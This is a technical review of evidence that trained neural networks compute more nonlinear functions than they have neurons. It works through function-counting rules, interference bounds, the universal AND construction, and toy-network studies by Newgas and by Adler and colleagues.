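# Empirical Evidence That Trained Neural Networks Compute in Superposition

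## What counts as computing in superposition

A neural network layer computes in superposition when it evaluates more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Each neuron contributes to many functions, and each function draws on several neurons. Researchers have constructed weights that do this and proved that they work. Whether ordinary training produces such weights is an empirical question, and the evidence comes from small networks trained on tasks with known answers and from measurements inside language models. Interpreting that evidence requires a rule for counting functions, because loose counting can make almost any layer appear to compute more functions than it has neurons.

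### Neurons, features and readouts

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Here that function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer consists of a linear map into a set of neurons followed by a linear map out of them. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, alternate MLP layers with attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text. They also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that later layers receive both.

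A feature is a property of the input, such as "the text is French", whose value a network may represent or compute. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions. A layer's activations (the list of its units' outputs) are a sum of one vector per feature, each scaled by that feature's value. A linear readout then recovers a feature's value by taking a weighted sum of the activations, possibly with a constant added. When an experimenter fits the weights to labelled examples, the readout is called a linear probe.

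A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions. If there are more features than dimensions, some of their directions overlap, and the readout of one feature also picks up part of any active feature that overlaps with it. This error, called interference, stays tolerable when features are sparse (only a few are active on any one input), because overlapping features are then rarely active at the same time.

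In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, in which a single number h = f₁ − f₂ encodes two features. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂ unless both features are active at once, so the total expected squared error is 2p². Storing only f₁ and always answering 0 for f₂ gives an expected squared error of p. With p = 0.01, the errors are 0.0002 and 0.01 respectively. The ReLU is essential because the best linear readout of h explains only half the variance of either feature, however sparse they are.

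### Storing features and computing functions

The example shows representation in superposition, which means storing more features than a layer has dimensions. It saved a dimension, but recovering the two features took two ReLUs, one for each. This kind of storage doesn't reduce the number of nonlinear units needed, whereas computation in superposition does. By 2026 researchers understood representation in superposition fairly well, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, could point to only a few toy models in which computation in superposition arises through training rather than hand design.

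Neurons that respond to more than one feature are, on their own, weak evidence for either. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features represented in perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and the layer represents no more features than before.

The baseline is the naive solution, which dedicates each neuron to one function and ignores the functions left over. The number of neurons it needs per function depends on the architecture. The absolute value, which Elhage and colleagues used as a test function, takes two neurons because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If a skip connection also supplies x, one neuron is enough, because |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x.

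### Counting functions

In a layer with N neurons, every linear readout is a weighted sum of N functions of the input, plus a constant. The readouts therefore span at most N + 1 dimensions, or N + 1 + m if a skip connection also supplies the m inputs. The constant and the inputs are available without the neurons, so the neurons contribute at most N independent functions.

Suppose a layer must compute the AND of every pair of m Boolean inputs, each 0 or 1. These ANDs are the m(m − 1)/2 products xᵢxⱼ, which are linearly independent of one another, of the inputs and of the constant. With more than N products, no choice of weights makes all of them exactly readable. So any claim that a layer computes more functions than it has neurons is about approximations, and it means little without an error level.

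How small can the error be? Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a floor for F features in d < F dimensions. Scale each readout so that it responds with exactly 1 to its own feature. Then the mean squared response to the other features is at least

(F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

To prove this, we put all the responses in an F-by-F matrix, whose diagonal sums to F and whose rank is at most d. For any matrix of rank d, the square of the diagonal sum is at most d times the sum of all squared entries, so the squared entries total at least F²/d. The diagonal accounts for F of that, and the rest is interference. The argument uses only the rank, so it also covers computed functions, with each column holding the neurons' outputs on an input that switches on a single target function. (A constant in the readout adds one to d.) For 100 functions and 50 neurons,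 the mean squared interference is at least 1/99, so the typical unwanted response is at least about 0.1.

Borobia and colleagues measured seven sets of random directions and found them at 1.0000 to 1.0005 times this floor, so closeness to the floor is not evidence of training.

Tolerating error can save a great deal of width. If every unwanted response has to stay below 1/F, the matrix still has full rank, so no width is saved. For a looser tolerance ε, a theorem by Alon, which *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) restates for symmetric matrices, puts the minimum number of dimensions at the order of log F / (ε² log(1/ε)). This minimum grows only logarithmically with F, which leaves room for large savings, but it grows almost as fast as 1/ε² as the tolerance tightens.

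How much error is acceptable depends on the function. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) distinguishes two standards. A feature is linearly separable if some threshold on a linear readout classifies every input correctly. It is ε-linearly represented if the readout is within ε of the true value, 0 or 1, on every input. The second standard is stricter, and it matters because later layers can compute with features that meet it. The paper gives an example of two linearly separable features whose AND no MLP layer can make linearly separable, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary.

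Any error below 1/2 gives the right answer after thresholding, but this is too weak a test of computation for AND, because (a + b)/2 − 1/4 uses no neurons and is always within 1/4 of a AND b. No linear function of the inputs has a smaller maximum error. For any linear function L, the combination L(1,1) − L(1,0) − L(0,1) + L(0,0) is 0, whereas for AND it is 1, so the sizes of the four errors must add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 1/4. For XOR, which is true when exactly one of a and b is true, the same combination is −2, so some error is at least 1/2 and thresholding fails. Marks (2024) points out this asymmetry in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. If a model represents a and b linearly, AND and OR are automatically linearly separable, but XOR is not. A probe that separates AND is therefore not evidence of computation, while one that separates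 XOR shows that the model computed something nonlinear.

It would be a mistake, though, to treat XOR as a further achievement on top of AND. The two are linked by an identity:

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b).

XOR equals a + b − 2(a AND b), which is 0 when both inputs are on and 1 when only one is. If a layer computes AND and the network still has a and b available, a linear readout can therefore produce XOR without extra neurons, though it doubles any error in the AND. OR is a + b − (a AND b), and all sixteen Boolean functions of a and b are weighted sums of a constant, a, b and a AND b. Each pair of inputs therefore adds only one nonlinear function to the count, whichever one the experimenter measures, so a thousand ANDs and a thousand XORs of the same pairs in a layer count as a thousand functions.

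### What the constructions predict

The best-known construction is for the universal AND task, which requires making the AND of every pair of m sparse Boolean inputs linearly readable from one layer. The naive solution uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals x₁ AND x₂. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1 on each, and set its bias to −1. The neuron outputs the number of its inputs that are on, minus one, or zero if none are on. It therefore fires when at least two are on, but its output doesn't show which two. Averaging all the neurons connected to both inputs in a pair gives the readout for that pair.

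When both members of the pair are on, every neuron in the average outputs at least 1. When only one is on, a neuron in the average fires only if it also reads from another active input. When neither is on, the neuron fires only if it reads from at least two other active inputs. Errors are therefore always overestimates, caused by other active inputs that happen to connect to the same neurons. Hänni and colleagues connect each input to each neuron with probability log² m/√N, so about log⁴ m neurons read from any given pair, and only a fraction log² m/√N of those also read from a given third input. With s inputs on, the error is of order s² log² m/√N when one member of the pair is on, and of order s³ log⁴ m/N when neither is. For a fixed s, a width of order log⁸ m/ε² brings every error below ε.

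That is far below m²/2 only when m is very large. Shi and colleagues note that log⁸ m (in base 2) is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ at a million inputs. With ε = 1/4, and ignoring constants, the formula gives about 4 × 10¹¹ neurons, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ for one neuron per pair. The theorem shows that sharing is possible in principle, but we can't use it to predict what a network with a few hundred neurons will do.

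The required width also depends on whether the inputs and outputs are in superposition. If the inputs are, Hänni and colleagues need about √m/ε² neurons, up to logarithmic factors. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) require one architecture to compute whichever list of m′ ANDs its parameters specify, with inputs and outputs both in superposition. They proved that this takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons at fixed depth and precision, and that √m′ · log m′ are enough. Merely representing m′ features can take as few as log m′ neurons.

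A case small enough to check by hand shows the mechanism. Take eight inputs, A to H, and fourteen neurons with bias −1. Hand-picked subsets replace the random ones here, so that the overlaps come out even:

ABCD, EFGH, ABEF, CDGH, ACEG, BDFH, ABGH, CDEF, ACFH, BDEG, ADEH, BCFG, ADFG, BCEH.

Every pair of inputs lies in exactly three of these subsets, and every triple in exactly one. There are 28 pairs, twice the number of neurons. To read A AND B, average the three neurons that read from both:

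| Inputs on | ABCD | ABEF | ABGH | Average | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C, D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C, E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A, C, E, G | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With at most two inputs on, the average is 1 when the answer is yes and at most 1/3 when it is no. Subtracting 1/6 puts every readout within 1/6 of the correct value, compared with 1/4 for readouts from the inputs alone. The identity then gives all 28 XORs to within 1/3, provided that a skip connection supplies the inputs. The neurons cannot supply them because all fourteen are zero when only one input is on. Sparsity matters because the readout can fail when more inputs are on. In the last row, A, C, E and G are on, and the average reaches 1 although B is off.

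Whether this layer beats the naive solution depends on how errors are scored. The naive solution uses its fourteen neurons to compute fourteen of the 28 pairs and outputs 0 for the rest. When exactly two of the eight inputs are on, it is perfect half the time and off by 1 on a single answer the other half, so its squared error, summed over the 28 answers, averages 0.5. The shared layer is always off by 1/6 on every answer, which gives a total of 28/36, or 0.78, so the naive solution does better. If errors are scored by their fourth power instead, the naive solution still averages 0.5, but the shared layer's total is 0.02.

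A better linear readout would not reduce the squared error much. The best rank-14 approximation to the 28-by-28 identity matrix has a squared error of 0.5 per input, the same as the naive score, and adding a constant to the readout lowers this to 0.46 at best. The storage example beat this limit only because a ReLU followed the readout. So training a network with a linear output on squared error may do little to encourage neuron sharing, even where sharing is possible, and failing to find sharing in such a network is weak evidence about networks trained on other losses.

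If training finds something like this construction, the trained network should show recognisable signs of it. Each input would have a codeword, which is the set of neurons that respond to it, and the codewords would overlap. Errors would be spread over all the functions, whereas the naive solution computes some functions exactly and leaves out the rest. Accuracy would fall as more inputs are active at once.

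### Four questions to ask of an experiment

1. Are there more nonlinear functions than neurons? The count should leave out constants, the inputs and anything that is a weighted sum of functions already counted. It also needs an error level, and for AND an error of 1/4 or more is no achievement.

2. Does the network beat the naive solution? The comparison has to use the same loss, and the targets have to be the nonlinear functions and nothing else. Bhagat and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, re-examined a 50-neuron network whose loss was better than that of computing 50 of 100 ReLUs, and traced the advantage to an unintended linear term in the training targets.

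3. Does it beat an untrained control, the same measurement on a network with random or shuffled weights? Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough random layer already makes every pairwise AND readable, so a good readout may owe nothing to training. If the experimenter fits the readout, the control needs a freshly fitted readout as well.

4. Does the network use the results? A probe shows that a value is available to the experimenter. Marks would normally reserve "linearly represents" for cases in which the model makes use of the direction, and Shi and colleagues likewise rank causal use as a separate claim from readability. In a toy network trained to output the functions, the loss settles the matter. In a language model it takes an intervention: change the supposed feature inside the network and see whether the behaviour that should depend on it changes too.

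## Networks trained to compute the AND of every pair of inputs

Hänni and colleagues proved that weights for the universal AND task exist, but their main construction leaves open whether gradient descent finds similar weights. To find out, Newgas trained small networks on the task, describing the first results in a March 2025 forum post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, and later work in *Compressed Computation* (2025). Training produced networks in which every neuron contributes to the readout of every pair, so each neuron serves more pairs than in the random-subset design.

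### The task and the loss

In the standard run, the network has m = 100 inputs, of which exactly s = 3 are on, and a hidden layer of N = 1,000 ReLU neurons. It computes

y = ReLU(Wv + b),  z = Ry + c,

where v is the list of inputs, y the neurons' outputs and z the answers. Gradient descent trains the input weights W and the biases b together with the linear readout (R and c). There is no skip connection. The output z has an entry for every ordered pair, so each of the 4,950 distinct ANDs appears twice.

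Exactly three inputs are on at a time, which slightly reduces the number of independent nonlinear functions among the targets. When an input is on, two of the 99 ANDs that involve it are true, so those ANDs always add up to twice the input. One hundred combinations of the targets are therefore linear in the inputs, which leaves 4,850 nonlinear functions, still almost five times the number of neurons.

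For any one input vector, almost every AND is false. Three pairs have both inputs on, 291 have one on, and 4,656 have neither. A network that always output 0 would be correct on 4,947 of the 4,950 pairs. Newgas therefore weighted the root-mean-square (RMS) loss so that the three kinds of pair contribute equally in expectation. An error on one true AND then counts as much as the same error on 1,552 pairs with neither input on. Newgas justifies this weighting by saying that the readout stands in for the rest of a larger network, which would need many Boolean functions and put uneven pressure on them.

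Newgas also applied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and trained each network for 6,000 epochs of 10,000 batches. Other runs used from 20 to 10,000 neurons and as many as 50 active inputs.

### How the trained network computes an AND

After training, each neuron's 100 input weights cluster around two values, a positive u and a negative l, with no visible pattern in which input gets which. Newgas gives u = 0.1 and l = −0.25 as representative values, with each weight taking the higher one with probability p of about 0.75. Only the signs and the ratio matter, since the readout can undo any positive rescaling. The average weight is close to zero (0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0125), so an extra active input barely shifts a neuron's sum on average.

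Pick any two inputs, v₁ and v₂. Their weights sort the neurons into four classes:

| Class | Weight on v₁ | Weight on v₂ | Share of neurons | Share at p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | high | p² | 56% |
| B1 | high | low | p(1 − p) | 19% |
| B2 | low | high | p(1 − p) | 19% |
| C | low | low | (1 − p)² | 6% |

The paper gives the share of class C as p(1 − p), which must be a mistake, because the four shares would then add up to more than 1.

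To see how the classes yield an AND, ignore the other inputs for a moment and set the bias to 0.05, as Newgas does for illustration. A class B1 neuron with only v₁ on then outputs 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. With only v₂ on, its sum is −0.25 + 0.05, which is negative, so it outputs 0. The full table is:

| Output | Neither on | Only v₁ on | Only v₂ on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
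| Class B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Class C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is v₁ AND v₂. Before the ReLU, A + C and B1 + B2 both equal (u + l)(v₁ + v₂) + 2b, so they cancel, and without the ReLU the last row would be 0 in every column. The 1 comes entirely from the ReLU setting the negative sums in B1, B2 and C to 0.

Newgas plotted the trained readout weights against the input weights and found this pattern of signs, positive for A and C and negative for B1 and B2. The weight per neuron is larger in C than in A because the total is spread over fewer neurons in C. The four class rows are linearly independent, so changing the weights in the sum can give any other truth table for two inputs. Three inputs would sort the neurons into eight classes and allow three-way functions, though with more error.

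In the real network a third input is always on, and Newgas treats its effect as random noise with mean zero. With the representative weights and the illustrative bias, we can also follow it exactly. A neuron with a high weight on all three active inputs outputs 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35. If one of the three weights is low, the sum is 0.2 − 0.25 + 0.05 = 0, and with more low weights it is negative. So each neuron fires only when it has a high weight on every active input, and the expected fraction of each class that fires is:

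| Inputs on | A | B1 | B2 | C | A + C − B1 − B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁, v₂ and one other | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| v₁ and two others | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ and two others | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| three others | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |

Other active inputs change how many neurons fire, but these changes cancel out whenever the AND is false. In the random-subset design, by contrast, interference always raises the readout.

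The remaining error is sampling noise, because the actual fractions in a finite network differ from the expected ones. Suppose the readout averages each class and rescales the result to give 1 for a true AND. With 1,000 neurons, the standard deviation of the error is then about 0.02 when both inputs are on, 0.06 when one is, and 0.11 when neither is. It is largest when neither input is on because all four classes are then active, and class C has only about 62 neurons to average over.

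These errors are small enough for a threshold at 1/2 to give the right answer almost every time, but they don't meet the theorem's stricter, worst-case standard. If the errors are roughly normal, about a hundred of the 4,656 pairs with neither input on would be off by more than 1/4 on a typical input. A trained readout can do better by adapting to the particular weights, but Newgas optimised an average loss, which doesn't bound the worst-case error.

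### Why the weights are dense

Newgas accounts for the dense weights by estimating the variance of the readout. If s other inputs are on and each adds u with probability p and l otherwise, the interference in one neuron's sum has variance

(u − l)² · s · p(1 − p).

Newgas assumes that passing through the ReLU multiplies this variance by a constant β. In the random-subset design, u = 1 and l = 0, and the readout for a pair averages over about Np² neurons, so its variance is about βs(1 − p)/(Np). The design's connection probability is p = log² m/√N, which makes the variance of order s/(√N log² m).

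In the trained circuit, p stays fixed as the network grows, and the readout combines all N neurons. Each neuron is noisier, but the readout averages over many more of them. The greater interference also makes the four classes harder to tell apart, so the readout weights have to grow. Newgas estimates the total weight on each class at about 4√s, which multiplies the variance by another factor of s, making it of order s²/N. By this estimate, the dense circuit does better when s grows more slowly than √N/log² m.

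Several steps are rough, and Newgas acknowledges that they lack proof. The estimate uses the same β for both designs, although their neurons fire at very different rates. It also counts s interfering inputs even when v₁ or v₂ is active. It covers only the variance and omits the upward bias of the sparse design, which averages (s − 1)p when one member of the pair is on. Including the bias would strengthen the case for dense weights.

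More seriously, the formula doesn't apply at the size Newgas trained. With m = 100 and N = 1,000, log² m is 44 (in base 2) and √N is 32. The dense circuit should do better than the sparse one only for s below about 0.7, yet it appears at s = 3. The sparse design's connection probability would be 1.4, which is impossible. With natural logarithms, the probability is 0.67, which is too high to be sparse, and the crossover is at s = 1.5.

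At this size it is better to calculate the errors directly from the designs. The figures below are such calculations, not losses that Newgas measured. They are for 1,000 neurons with three of 100 inputs on, and each of the three kinds of pair has a third of the weight, as in Newgas's loss.

| Design | Weighted RMS error |
|---|---|
| Naive solution: 1,000 pairs exact, 0 for the rest | 0.52 |
| Best linear function of the inputs | 0.24 |
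| 100 neurons pass on the inputs, 900 compute one pair each | 0.21 |
| Random subsets of about 11 inputs, weights 0 and 1 | 0.12 |
| Dense weights of 0.1 and −0.25, p = 0.75 | 0.07 |

The last two rows use simple averages over neurons, and a trained readout would lower the loss in both. So Newgas's conclusion holds at this size, even though the asymptotic argument doesn't apply here. Dense sharing does better than sparse sharing, and both do better than designs that use each neuron for a single purpose. The naive solution is a weak baseline for this loss, since even a linear function of the inputs does much better.

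That ranking depends heavily on the reweighting. If every pair counted equally, always answering 0 would give a total squared error of 3 per input, one for each true AND, and the naive solution would give 2.4. The dense circuit with its simple readout would give about 58, nearly all from small errors on the thousands of false ANDs. Scaling its outputs down optimally would reduce the total only to 2.9. Training a network with a linear output on squared error normally does little to favor shared neurons, but the extra weight on true ANDs favors them here.

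Newgas does not explain the particular values of u, l and p. The simplified circuit may partly explain the skew towards high weights. Raising p makes class A larger and more reliable when the AND is true, but it also shrinks class C and makes false ANDs noisier. If a neuron still fires only when all three active inputs have high weights, the calculated error is lowest near p = 0.65, and it is slightly lower at p = 0.75 than with an even split.

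### Sharing without a shortage of neurons

With 4,950 neurons, the network could use a separate neuron for every pair and make no errors. Newgas found no sign of this solution at that width, and the dense pattern continued at 5,000 and 10,000 neurons. So a shortage of neurons can't be the only reason pairs share them.

In the forum post, Newgas attributes the pattern to weight decay, which favours many small weights over a few large ones. Comparing the sums of squared weights, leaving out biases, supports this explanation. The one-neuron-per-pair solution needs two input weights of 1 for each neuron and two readout weights of 1, because each pair appears twice in the output, so its sum is 4 × 4,950 = 19,800. The dense circuit has far more weights, 495,000 in the first layer alone, but they are so small that its sum is only about 6,100 with the best scaling between the two layers. Its weight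 decay penalty is therefore about a third as large, but the one-neuron-per-pair solution is exact and has a lower loss before the penalty is added. Which solution training finds depends on the strength of the penalty and on where gradient descent starts. Training without weight decay would test the explanation, but neither the paper nor the post reports such a run.

Training doesn't always produce dense codewords either. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, a network with continuous inputs and a different loss learned sparse codewords, which are much closer to the random subsets used in the theory.

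### How much of this is due to training?

Newgas also ran a control that froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. The readout weights formed a similar pattern, and the loss was worse only by a constant factor. So random input weights are enough to achieve most of what the trained network does. Training the first layer turns a broad spread of weights into two values and lowers the error somewhat.

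The learned circuit differs from the sparse construction in the theory, but its pattern, A + C − B1 − B2, also appears in Hänni and colleagues' proof of a theorem about random Gaussian weights. The readout in that proof gives a neuron positive weight if its weights on the two inputs have the same sign and negative weight otherwise. The abstract of Newgas's paper describes the circuit as different from the theoretical constructions, but a commenter on the post pointed out that the theory paper already had a dense one. Newgas replied that the exact distribution of weights probably matters little. Newgas thinks two-valued weights are somewhat more efficient because a Gaussian weight is sometimes close to zero, and the neuron then contributes little for that input.

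The weights divided less neatly into two values when Newgas mixed examples with different numbers of active inputs, perhaps because different values suit different sparsity levels. Newgas doubts that such a clean division would appear outside toy models. A model restricted to two-valued weights also converged more slowly than one in which every weight could vary freely.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a layer can compute thousands of ANDs using shared neurons and a trained readout. It is weaker evidence about what gradient descent does to the layer itself, because an untrained layer performs almost as well. In the paper's appendix, Newgas similarly suggests that if sparse binary features lie in sufficiently random directions, any Boolean function of them can be read out linearly with some error.

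### Where training fails

The dense circuit needs sparse inputs. Newgas found that from about s = 10, training began to settle on worse solutions, particularly when there were no more neurons than inputs. Some networks learned an additive approximation, outputting roughly 0.4(vᵢ + vⱼ) for each pair. Others left the input weights near their initial values and relied on the readout alone.

The value 0.4 gives the lowest loss among answers of the form α(vᵢ + vⱼ), which require no nonlinearity. Such an answer is exact when both inputs are off, wrong by α when one is on, and wrong by 1 − 2α when both are on. With the three cases weighted equally, the squared error is proportional to α² + (1 − 2α)², which is smallest at α = 0.4. A threshold at 0.6 would still classify every pair correctly, so the failure would not show up in an accuracy score.

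Relying on the readout alone is a different kind of failure. At s = 3, a random first layer supports useful readouts, so a network whose input weights didn't change during training may still compute something, but training the first layer contributed nothing to that computation.

If the error variance grows as s²/N, as Newgas's formula indicates, going from three active inputs to ten takes about eleven times as many neurons for the same error. In the plot of readout weights at s = 50 and N = 100, where half the inputs are on, the neurons with low weights on both inputs no longer receive positive readout weights, so the C term that completes the four-class combination is missing.

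Newgas didn't map the boundary between these regimes in detail. The paper scores how close the weights come to two values across a range of N and s, but the score has a narrow range. It takes each weight's distance from the nearer of its neuron's highest and lowest weights, divides by twice the gap between those two, and subtracts the result from 1. Weights spread evenly over the gap already score 0.875, so only scores well above that indicate two-valued weights.

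### What the experiment leaves open

Each input has its own unit and each answer has its own output, so only the hidden neurons are shared. Newgas chose this setup to separate compressed computation, the paper's term for reusing a few neurons, from computation on features that are already in superposition. The network still computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. But a layer inside a language model would probably also have to read overlapping features and write its results into a limited space, and both would add interference. In the forum post, Newgas lists superposed inputs, or at least noisy ones, as a next step.

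The readout is also very large. The first layer has 100,000 weights and the readout has 10 million, so each distinct AND gets two separate sets of 1,000 trained readout weights. Adler and Shavit derived their lower bound on neurons from a lower bound on parameters, and Newgas notes that the toy network avoids that limit because it restricts only the number of neurons. The result therefore doesn't show whether gradient descent would find a useful shared circuit with a small readout. A later layer in a real network could have wide readouts for some pairs, but is unlikely to have them for all pairs.

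As of late 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated these runs. When Shi and colleagues discuss whether training finds the theoretical constructions, they cite the absolute-value model, the compressed-ReLU networks and a study of sparse AND formulas as trained examples, but don't mention the universal AND network. Newgas's scaling estimate is also still untested. Newgas asks whether the loss follows the variance formula and proposes doing enough runs to fit a scaling law.

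Newgas also names two changes to the training objective that might alter the result. One is to weight inputs by how often they occur together, since real features are rarely independent. The other is to train the network to compute only some of the pairs. When it must compute all 4,950 ANDs, every input has the same role and there is no structure for the weights to exploit, which may be part of why random assignments of high and low weights do so well.

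## Networks trained to recognise chosen pairs of inputs

When a task depends only on certain pairs of inputs, training can fit the weights to those pairs. Two studies trained small networks on such tasks and worked out from the weights how the networks function. In both, several pairs share each neuron. Neither study clearly shows a network computing more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, partly because most of the networks had a single yes-or-no output, which can be correct even if the network never computes the pairs separately.

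### Codes in the signs of the weights

The first study, *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025), tests whether gradient descent produces the codes described in the theory, in a scheme Adler and Shavit call feature channel coding. Each AND gets a code, meaning a set of neurons, and both of its inputs, a and b, connect to every neuron in the set. Each neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), so the AND appears on all of them. Codes may overlap, and the more neurons a code has, the less any one shared neuron matters.

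The first example is a network with 16 inputs, 16 ReLU neurons and one output. Its target is a formula of eight clauses joined by OR. Each clause is the AND of two inputs, and each input belongs to exactly one clause, so the formula is true if at least one clause has both its inputs on. The training set had 30,000 random input vectors, each with two to six of the 16 inputs on, and the formula was true for half of them.

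To read the codes, Adler and colleagues sort the neurons by the sign of their output weight. Neurons with a positive output weight push the answer towards yes. In these neurons, the bias is clearly negative and the two inputs of a clause have nearly identical weights, which are positive in some neurons and negative in others. A clause's code is the set of neurons where both weights are positive. The code for x₃ AND x₁₁ is neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and the code for x₉ AND x₁₃ is neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14.

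Neuron 4 belongs to the codes of four clauses. It also fires when x₃ and x₄ are on, although x₄ is paired with x₀ and the correct answer is no. But x₃ and x₄ share only neurons 0 and 4, whereas x₃ and x₁₁ share six neurons, so x₃ and x₄ push the output towards yes much less strongly.

The network also uses neurons with a negative output weight. In these neurons, the weights from a clause's two inputs tend to have opposite signs, so they roughly cancel when both inputs are on, and the neuron can fire when only one is. Adler and colleagues compare this to an XOR. Neuron 3 has positive weights from both x₃ and x₄, so it fires on that false pair and offsets neurons 0 and 4. Its weights from x₃ and x₁₁, which do form a clause, have opposite signs, so it is mostly inactive when both are on.

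The first-layer weights are enough to recover the formula. Adler and colleagues took the absolute value of every weight and paired each input with the one whose weights correlated most closely with its own. They tried this on ten random formulas for each of several layer sizes and training-set sizes. The method found nearly all the pairs whenever the network had seen enough data to generalise.

The method requires knowing the direction of each input. In further runs, a fixed matrix mixed the inputs before they reached the layer, and the raw weights looked random. Multiplying the weights by the mixing matrix recovered the codes, but nobody knows the equivalent matrix for a language model.

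With sixteen neurons for eight clauses, this network could have given each clause its own neuron, but it learned overlapping codes instead. Newgas saw the same thing in the dense AND circuit. Adler and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that gradient descent is more likely to end at a solution with overlapping codes because there are many more of these than solutions without them.

### More clauses for the same neurons

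To test capacity, Adler and colleagues switched to clauses with four inputs each. The networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons, the formulas had 2 to 64 clauses, and each result is an average over ten random formulas. True examples satisfied a chosen clause, while false examples had only three of that clause's four inputs on, plus others, so that every example had four to six inputs on in total.

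At all three widths, training error began when the number of clauses reached the number of neurons, which is also the point at which one neuron per clause stops being enough. Shi and colleagues count the study among the trained examples of computation in superposition, but Adler and colleagues, who ran it, say they don't really achieve superposition in these experiments. They also don't compare the error beyond that point with that of the naive solution.

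The codes do appear in the trained weights. With four clauses and 64 neurons, each clause had about 14 neurons with all four weights positive and a positive output weight, compared with about two expected from random signs. As the number of clauses grew, the number of such neurons per clause fell towards the random level, and errors began once it dropped below about 1.5 to 2.

Adler and colleagues explain the threshold with a packing argument. About half the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of those neurons' input weights are positive. If all of them were positive, four inputs from different clauses would look like a complete clause. With 32 inputs, N neurons therefore have about 8N of these positive input weights. Each appearance of a clause in a neuron uses four, so there is room for about 2N appearances, or two per clause when there are as many clauses as neurons. This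 is an estimate rather than a strict limit, because when there are more than eight clauses, some must share inputs, and one positive weight can serve several clauses.

The comparison with random weights covers only the sign patterns. The study didn't test a network with a frozen random first layer and a trained readout, so it's unclear how much of the accuracy depends on the learned codes.

Some of the same researchers studied narrower networks in a follow-up, *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025). They trained eight neurons on eight four-input clauses and found clear codes for only four of the clauses. Test accuracy was 78.7%, where recognising four clauses perfectly and missing the other four would give 75%. They then split each neuron in two, keeping the inputs of each clause together and the number of nonzero weights fixed. After further training, accuracy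 was 99.4%, compared with 88.7% for a random split.

Interference between clauses clearly hurt the original network. The network had enough neurons to solve the task perfectly, since eight are enough with one per clause, but training did not find such a solution.

Kong and colleagues also kept eight neurons and varied the number of clauses, with a trainable linear layer in front. The last column below gives the naive solution's accuracy, calculated from their description of the data.

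| Clauses | Trained network | One neuron per clause |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86.8% | 100% |
| 8 | 80.6% | 100% |
| 16 | 79.2% | about 76% |
| 32 | 76.6% | about 65% |

With 32 clauses, the trained network beats the naive solution by about 12 points, which could reflect computation in superposition or, more simply, counting active inputs. Kong and colleagues generate false examples by discarding any that satisfy a clause. Examples with many active inputs are the most likely to be discarded, especially when there are many clauses, so the remaining false examples have fewer active inputs than the true ones. Counting active inputs is linear and doesn't require computing any clauses. Without a test set in which true and false examples have matching numbers of active inputs, we can't say how much of the 76.6% comes from recognising clauses.

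### How much of a network the codes explain

Adler and colleagues tested the codes most directly on a pattern-matching task. A network with 128 inputs, 128 neurons and one output had to detect whether four consecutive inputs were on. Except for occasional all-zero false examples, every example had six inputs on within a stretch of eight, and the network was not given the location of the run. Test accuracy was 99%.

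The codes for the 125 possible runs of four occupied 70 neurons, all with negative biases. On average, a run had 12.8 coding neurons and two runs shared 2.4. These neurons accounted for 64% of the contributions to the output, so a good part of the computation happened outside the codes.

To test whether the codes alone are enough to tell which runs are present, Adler and colleagues wrote a decoder that reports a run when every neuron in its code exceeds a threshold calculated from the weights. Over 50 trained networks, the decoder had a false positive rate of 6.8% and a false negative rate of 7.7%, compared with 0.7% and 1.7% for the networks themselves. The decoder named exactly the right set of runs 82.6% of the time. Half the examples contain no run, and on those it only has to report nothing. On the other half, the figures imply that it was exactly right about 72% of the time.

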